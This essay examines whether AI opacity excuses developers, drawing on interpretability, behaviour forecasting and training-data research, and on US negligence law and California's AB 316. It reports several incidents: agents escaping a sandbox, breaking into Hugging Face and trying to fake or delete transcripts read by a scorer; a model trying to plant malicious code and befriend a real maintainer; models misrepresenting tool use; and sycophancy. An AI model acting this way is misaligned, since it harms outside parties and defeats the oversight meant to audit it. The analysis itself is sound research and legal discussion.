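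Work like this has changed what interpretability researchers are trying to do. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier.

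Interpretability tools are improving while models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, developers will have to rely more on reading activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

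### What nobody knows and what only outsiders don't know

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete these transcripts because they expected a scoring program to read them. METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

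The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. Henry argues that the model seemed opaque because nobody had examined its inner workings. He concedes that the available tools might not have worked, since they perform poorly on large models that work for a long time in complicated environments. But nobody could try them without access to the model.

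Nobody knows what most of a large model's parameters do. Nobody has a complete account of how such a model writes an ordinary paragraph, or can guarantee that a translation of its activations is correct.

Other things are unknown only to people outside the developer. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the text it produces, but the developer can record its activations, suppress some of them and run it again. Outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's results hold for the most advanced closed models, but the developers of those models could repeat the tests and publish what they found, including the cases in which their tools failed.

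To explain the overdose, a developer would need the conversation, the exact version of the model used and a team with the right tools. They could replay the conversation with small changes, as Kroll suggests, then trace the features behind the dose and suppress those features to check the result. They might well fail, as Lindsey and colleagues did with most of their prompts. A developer who has tried all this can fairly say that nobody knows why the chatbot gave that dose, but one who deleted the model or never looked can say only that they don't know themselves.

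## How well developers can predict behaviour from data and tests

A developer may know roughly how often its chatbot will recommend an overdose even if it cannot explain why the chatbot recommended one in a particular case. The argument for excusing developers relies on the premise that they cannot make such predictions without such explanations. Car insurers know very little about what their customers are thinking when they drive, yet they predict fairly accurately how many will crash next year, though not which ones. Whether developers can predict as accurately as insurers depends on what they are trying to predict.

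### Average loss and known faults

Developers are best at predicting a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a larger model. A common form of the curve is L = c + a/C^b, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are estimated from the small models. If c is 1.5, a is 1 and b is 0.1, one unit of computing power gives a loss of 2.5, 1,000 units give about 2, and a million give about 1.75. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The curve holds only for one way of training, so a developer who changes the data or the method has to fit a new one.

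Developers learn little about harm from a model's loss because it averages prediction error over an enormous amount of text. An extra zero can turn a safe dose into an overdose while barely changing that average.

Developers can also predict many of a model's faults before they train it. Rane considers it foreseeable that a model will reflect patterns in its training data, and that it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Anyone who works with language models knows that they invent facts and sources and sometimes reproduce memorised text, such as song lyrics, so a developer can't claim to be surprised when a new model makes up a court case. But every language model makes things up sometimes, so to decide whether a particular model is fit for release, the developer needs to know how often it does so.

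### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

OpenAI has tried to forecast such rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
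4. Have another model check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
5. After the release, check real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content such as sexual material. The new method was right 92% of the time on those categories, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

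For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers would have predicted about as well overall by assuming that rates of misbehaviour had not changed since the previous model. The simulation was more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates did change. The overall result is disappointing for the method, but it also counts against the claim that models are unpredictable, because it suggests that a developer can make a decent forecast from the previous model's rates.

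The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

Rare failures are harder to predict. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one.

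Simulating conversations does help address Amodei's worry that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

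### Choosing what a model learns

Forecasts of this kind predict what a finished model will do. Developers have more control when they can decide this beforehand by choosing the training data, and they largely can for knowledge of a particular topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little about the biology useful for making weapons. They removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Then they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on all of it.

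The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the other models on unrelated subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

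Filtering does not prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with such information. The results may not carry over to every kind of model. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that filtering worked well in open-weight models of proteins but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

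Tendencies are harder to filter out of training data than topics. A developer can search for the names of viruses, but no list of words will find all the text that might make a model flatter its users. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such text, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the method. An automated procedure takes a description of a trait, such as flattery, and collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't. It then averages the model's activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other.

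Suppose a model has two neurons. Their average activations are 4 and 2 in flattering answers, and 1 and 2 in candid ones. The difference, 3 and 0, is the persona vector for flattery, and it shows that only the first neuron's activation differs between the two kinds of answer. A developer can run each candidate training example through the model and measure how far its activations point in that direction. Training on an example that scores much higher than the model's usual answers is likely to make the model give more flattering answers, so the developer can leave it out. But this works only if someone has thought to check for flattery.

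### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. Before announcing the results, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each outcome on a long list of possible results would be. Those researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

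*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts two control experiments. Training on secure code did not make the model malicious, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and whether the user had wanted it.

Researchers at OpenAI soon found that the problem also occurred outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*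 (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% in models that researchers had deliberately misaligned with medical, financial and sports data, respectively.

Even data with no malicious content can produce a weaker version of the effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that 5.9% of coherent replies were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones.

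Wang and colleagues think this happens because of the characters a model learns to imitate during its original training. A model that has read many stories can write like a villain. Villains give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to write like one, and it can then behave badly in other ways too. The researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Activating it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later searched a million web documents for text linked to such features in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

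Giordani argues that the fine-tuning only erodes a model's earlier safety training. In one family of models, the misaligned version assigned a murderous sentence about the same probability as the version before safety training did. But Wang and colleagues also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

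Cloud and colleagues reported an odder effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their procedure:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and throw out any answer that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
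4. Ask the student 50 questions designed to reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often chooses cats, although it was trained only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a reply.

Instructing the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. This slightly changes which sequences the teacher writes. As the student learns to imitate these sequences, it learns to add a similar list to its own activations, and so comes to love cats too. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a harmful trait might pass between them in the same way.

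Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Cloud and colleagues attributed it to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters, and did not find it between models that had started from different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two models need not share their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. Using a teacher from another family of models may therefore not be the safeguard that the earlier result might have suggested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, which would suggest a different precaution. In November 2026, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* extended the finding to transfer between kinds of data, such as text and images.

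### Whether a published surprise becomes foreseeable

A developer who has read these papers knows that harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour, but may not be able to tell which data will do so.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effects of such data without training on it. They ran the data through a model, averaged the resulting activations and added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. They then compared the answers with those of a model that had trained on the data. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite animal, leader or place:

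| Subject favoured by the data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan prediction has the right direction, but a developer who expected 22% would be badly unprepared for 98%. The New York prediction is wrong, and the researchers cannot yet explain why. They also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, so a developer who had to choose a multiple beforehand might do worse. Even so, the method outperformed a keyword search and a language model that read the data, neither of which detected any of the four preferences.

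In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether misalignment can be predicted. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They then asked leading language models over 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this data make this failure clearly more common?" For each question, the language models read 100 examples from the dataset and gave a probability.

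The researchers paired cases in which the failure became more common with cases in which it did not, and measured how often a forecaster gave the first kind a higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%. The leading models scored between 48% and 65%. Chen and colleagues then built their own forecaster, in which an AI agent searches the whole dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model showed it before training. This forecaster scored 80%.

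The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a set of questions in which half the answers were yes. That is well above chance, but a developer who relied on it would still make many mistakes. In the original test set, the failure became more common in only about 22% of cases. If the forecaster were right 70% of the time whether or not the failure became more common, then in 1,000 such cases it would correctly warn of 154 increases, miss 66, and raise 234 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong.

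The experiment also used small datasets and measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to clean up real training data, models usually did better on such questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in conversation. The forecaster was also told which failure to look for, something nobody knew before Betley and colleagues published their results.

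Now that these findings are published, a developer who fine-tunes a model on bad advice cannot say that nobody knew the damage might spread to other subjects. It can still honestly say that it did not know whether its particular dataset would have this effect, but it can find out by training the model and testing it. The tests are also improving. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found no misalignment in ordinary tests until at least a quarter of the examples were incorrect, but the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5%. Subliminal traits can also be studied in a student model after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's parameters, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses an automated search for wording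 to describe them.

### Two failures after release

These experiments used artificial data. The faults that have embarrassed companies in public were less exotic.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began to withdraw the update the next day.

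OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement to honesty. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had several warnings. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

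OpenAI probably could not have calculated how the changes would combine, but it did not need to, because it could have shown the model a few hundred terrible business plans and counted how many the model praised. Instead it relied on users' approval, which is a poor test for flattery because flattery pleases people.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a worse failure that July, when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on the social network X and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a software update on the night of 7 July that had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

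xAI found the cause by experiment. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, the company says that it ran "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three lines of the instructions as responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. It does not take a theory of neural networks to guess how a chatbot with these instructions might answer a hateful post. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that just days earlier xAI had publicly instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

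Musk gave other explanations, first saying that Grok had been too compliant with its users. On 12 July, according to Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the model underneath the instructions. This is compatible with the company's statement, because the instructions may have brought out something that Grok had learned from its training data. The difference matters because a company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but may have to train a new model to get rid of what the old one learned.

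Both companies found likely causes without explaining what any parameter did. OpenAI's failure was mainly one of judgement, since it overruled a warning. By its own account, xAI failed to keep track of its software. A trial run with the instructions actually in use could have revealed the problem before the public found it.

### The British test incident

Specialists who study dangerous behaviour can also misjudge it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them access to the open internet with some safety filters switched off. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious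 code into a real software project and created an account to win over its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying the behaviour was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The institute had mistakenly set up the tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more drastic methods. It also had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

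The technical paper does not establish how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. In October AISI published a further investigation into why the model attempted the attack.

Anthropic investigated several similar incidents in its own tests that month. It found that its models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken harmful actions to complete a task. It had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier reports on its models. AISI and Anthropic could therefore have expected some recklessness, but they had no good way to predict how far it would go in a new setting.

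AISI could have prevented the attack without predicting it. If the agents had worked on an isolated network, they could not have reached a real person, whatever they tried to do.

### How far choosing data amounts to control

In one sense, people control an outcome if they can decide on it beforehand and then bring it about. In this sense, choosing data gives developers good control over some of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, set out to build models that knew little about dangerous biology, and succeeded. Developers have much less control over a model's character, because data that looks harmless can pass on a trait, and training on bad advice about one subject can make a model behave badly on others. They have even less control over single answers. For example, nobody knows how to choose data so that a chatbot will never recommend an overdose.

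Developers can also control a model's behaviour with less foresight by training it, testing it and training it again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the misalignment they could measure. Any developer willing to delay a release can use this process, and it makes the original choice of data matter less. Developers who did not foresee the effects of their data can still be expected to notice them.

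Prediction from data and tests works only for faults that somebody tests for. If a developer has a test for a certain kind of misbehaviour, and people will use the new model much as they used the last one, the developer can often estimate the rate of that misbehaviour to within a factor of five. It can't predict which users will be affected or exactly what the model will write. When a developer gives a model new powers, such as access to the open internet, it may know what kind of problem could arise and still badly underestimate how serious the problem will be.

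Developers can at least limit how many people first encounter a fault that nobody has thought of. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, volunteers who have 100,000 conversations will see it about ten times, and one of them may report it before the update reaches the other 500 million users.

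## How specific foresight must be for a developer to be at fault

A developer may know that about one in 10,000 conversations will go badly wrong, but not which ones. The argument that opacity excuses developers relies on the rule that people are not responsible for what they could not predict. American negligence law has a similar rule, but it usually requires only that a reasonable person could have foreseen the general kind of harm.

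Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. That may be true, but foreseeability depends on what someone should have expected beforehand, not on whether they can explain the harm afterwards. A bakery that keeps cracked jars above its mixing bowls can expect glass in the bread, even if it never finds out which jar a splinter came from.

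### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused an injury, and that the link between the breach and the injury was close enough (proximate cause). As Abungu explains, foreseeability can matter to duty, which a judge decides, and to breach and proximate cause, which a jury usually decides.

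The best-known dispute about duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a package fall. The fireworks inside exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because the guard could not have foreseen any danger to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote. The disagreement matters in practice because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before a jury hears it.

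States still differ on how to decide whether there was a duty. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty. Iowa and Nebraska also presume one, but strong reasons of public policy can defeat the presumption. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case.

To decide whether a defendant breached a duty, a jury considers how likely an injury was, how serious it could be and what precautions the defendant could have taken. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. The second driver owes far more in damages, but they were equally careless because they took the same risk.

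To assess proximate cause, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail on proximate cause if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. But courts have accepted some very odd chains of events. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable, although nobody could have described it in advance.

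### One death described in two ways

Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies.

The family's lawyer and the developer's lawyer may both describe what happened accurately. The family's lawyer will say that an agent that ranks patients may rank an urgent one too low, and that the patient may then die. The developer can hardly deny that this was foreseeable. The developer's lawyer will say that the agent's planning interacted with this hospital's data in a way nobody had seen before, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the result.

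In Oregon, the family would get past the question of duty. In Iowa or Nebraska, the developer could argue that AI benefits patients so much that the law should not expose its makers to open-ended claims, and Abungu thinks a judge might agree. In a state where courts examine the facts closely, the family might have to show before trial that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable, and could lose at that stage. The family would have a better chance before a jury, which would ask whether the developer took reasonable care against scheduling errors. The death of a patient who waited too long is just the kind of harm that makes such errors dangerous.

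Chatbots raise the same problem. Anyone in the industry can foresee that a chatbot may encourage self-harm, but nobody can foresee which user it will happen with, when, or after what conversation.

Litigants already describe harm as broadly or narrowly as suits their case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and also alleges that the company's models "do not behave predictably". These statements are consistent if the first is about the kind of harm and the second is about the details. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI describes the harm narrowly. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

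### Choosing a description

Whether an event counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described, since enough detail makes any event unforeseeable and a description as vague as "AI may cause harm" makes almost any event foreseeable. A sensible way to choose a description is to ask which harms a precaution would have prevented.

The Hand formula, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats a defendant as careless for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the scheduling agent could ask a nurse to confirm any decision to lower a heart patient's priority, at a cost of $100,000 a year in nurses' time. Without this check, the agent's errors would kill one patient every two years on average. If we value a life at $10 million, the expected loss is 0.5 × $10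 million, or $5 million a year. This is more than the check would cost, so the developer was careless to leave it out.

The broader description of the death is the right one for judging this precaution, because the nurse would also catch the agent's other scheduling errors. The developer's description covers only this exact sequence of events. If the chance that this sequence kills someone is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is only $1,000 a year, and the check looks like a waste of money because the calculation leaves out the other errors.

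A rough forecast would be enough for the developer to see this. OpenAI's predictions of how often its models would misbehave were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If the hospital agent's developer had underestimated deaths by a factor of five, it would still have expected $1 million of harm a year, ten times the cost of the check.

A description can also be too broad to be useful. "The agent may harm someone" covers leaked records, wrong drug orders and delayed surgery. No single precaution prevents all of these, so a developer who knew only this would not know what to fix.

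### Herbosch's case for keeping the law

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI's unpredictability does not prevent negligence law from applying, because only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Developers know that their systems make errors, and the harm those errors can cause is usually clear from the system's task. A self-driving car may hit something, and a program that reads medical scans may miss a tumour. Herbosch therefore favours targeted changes to existing law over a new legal regime, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

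Herbosch finds it harder to say how good a system has to be. A program that looks for tumours can raise a false alarm or miss a tumour. Missing one is usually worse, but a program that raises too many false alarms is no use to a doctor. Developers often combine the two kinds of error into one score, but no such score suits every use. At some point, further training also costs more than it is worth. A developer is not necessarily negligent if its program performs worse than a doctor or a competitor's product, since the program may be faster or reach more patients. The developer should still warn customers about errors and keep accurate records of how the system performs. The developer may also have to require a person's approval where a mistake could do serious harm.

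This approach rejects opacity as an excuse while still protecting a developer who takes reasonable care. Its main weakness is the premise that current AI is "weak", meaning limited to specific tasks with readily identifiable harms. That describes a scheduling agent well, but not an agent that can browse the web, write programs and send messages. During the British test, Claude Mythos 5 created an account to win over a real software maintainer, which is quite unlike misreading a scan. The more an agent can do, the longer the list of foreseeable harms and the less it helps a developer decide what to guard against. But a developer can shorten the list by restricting what the agent can do in each setting. For example, an agent that schedules surgery has no need to post on social media.

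*Acting with AI* (2026) is more pessimistic than Herbosch. It describes the legal frameworks for assigning responsibility as "breaking down" now that AI systems pursue goals over longer periods. But it analyses the problem using concepts it calls familiar to tort law, such as control, reliance and foreseeability, so it disagrees with Herbosch less than it first appears to.

### Abungu's proposal

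Abungu agrees with Herbosch that the category of harm should be enough, but worries that in some states a judge will dismiss the case before a jury can consider it. The proposal has three parts:

1. Where the law already makes it easy for injured people to establish foreseeability, leave it alone.
2. Where it does not, change how judges decide whether there was a duty. States that presume a duty should let policy reasons defeat it only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. States that examine the facts closely should treat a broad category as foreseeable: any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's autonomous agent.
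3. Leave breach and proximate cause to juries, who can consider the details.

Under this proposal, the heart patient's family would normally satisfy the duty requirement in any state. They would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless, and the developer could respond with its test results or evidence that the hospital had misused the agent.

The proposal covers only personal injuries caused by agents that carry out several steps by themselves. It would not help someone who loses their savings because of an agent's mistake.

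Abungu justifies the proposed change by arguing that developers chose designs that made their agents unpredictable. It would be reasonable even if developers had no other choice, because the details of a failure are a poor reason to dismiss a case before anyone has examined what the developer did to prevent that kind of failure.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make people more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter to breach and proximate cause, which largely answers the objection. Abungu adds that the change might encourage general caution, such as by making developers prefer more transparent models. This second argument is less convincing, because developers don't know how to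 build a transparent model that can do the same work.

Another objection is that the change would discourage useful innovation. Abungu answers that it would affect few cases and that careful developers could still win. They could, but letting more cases reach a jury would cost them money, because trials are expensive and a developer who expects to win may still pay to settle.

Judges may not accept the proposal. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it is unclear how courts will decide whether an injury from AI was foreseeable, and Abungu accepts that different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. Courts in at least 36 American jurisdictions explicitly treat public policy as central to duty, so many judges could refuse to recognise a duty if they feared that doing so would hurt the industry. Kentucky's courts, however, moved away from examining the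 facts so closely, largely because judges there had been dismissing too many cases before trial, so courts can evidently make this kind of change without AI being the reason.

### When not looking is careless

Under negligence law, what a defendant should have known matters as well as what it actually knew. A developer therefore cannot escape liability by not testing its model if a reasonable developer would have tested it. Whether a reasonable developer would have done so depends on how likely and serious the harm was, and on how much the test would have cost.

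Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers medical questions. Everyone in the field knows that language models invent facts. A wrong dose can kill, and a few hundred test questions cost very little, so releasing the chatbot without asking them would be careless. But a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 had little reason to check whether it would become malicious on other subjects. Other researchers were very surprised when Betley and colleagues found this effect. In many cases between these two, the harm will be serious but the test will be expensive or unreliable.

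Juries have to avoid judging developers by hindsight. After a patient has died, the missing test looks obvious, but beforehand it was one of thousands that the developer could have run. Earlier warnings are better evidence of carelessness. OpenAI, for example, had several warnings about sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update. If the update had injured someone, a jury could easily have concluded that the company should have tested for sycophancy.

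In an ordinary negligence case, it makes little difference why a developer did not run a test. If a reasonable developer would have run it, a developer who skipped it to avoid creating evidence and one who forgot it both breached their duty.

The reason a developer didn't know about a danger matters more when the law requires actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can count as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. If courts applied this test to AI, it might cover a developer who kept doctors off the testing team after staff had seen the chatbot recommend dangerous doses. It would not cover a developer who had never thought about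 doses, although that developer might still be negligent.

An injured person also has to show that the missing test would have made a difference. Investigators can sometimes run the test later on a saved copy of the model, but not if the developer has deleted it. Abungu cites cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's own conduct had made evidence hard to obtain. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. Abungu uses such cases to argue for a looser foreseeability requirement, but they more directly support shifting the burden of proof. A developer who failed to run a test it should have run would then have to show that the test would have found nothing.

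### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars one version of the excuse. When a plaintiff sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law defines AI broadly enough to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.

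Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For the developer of the hospital agent, the rule works roughly like this:

| Developer's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of error | Yes |
| The patient would have died even with prompt surgery | Yes |
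| The hospital ignored our instructions | Yes |

The version of the bill that the legislature's committees considered in May and June 2025 lacked the part that preserves these arguments. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and would risk imposing strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that lawmakers were deciding what defendants could not argue before settling when plaintiffs could sue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California.

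TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then jointly raised a more careful objection. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case, and that defendants could still present relevant evidence in reply. The legislature later wrote this protection for defendants into the bill, in almost the same terms as the objection. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly accepted the amendments by 78 votes to none.

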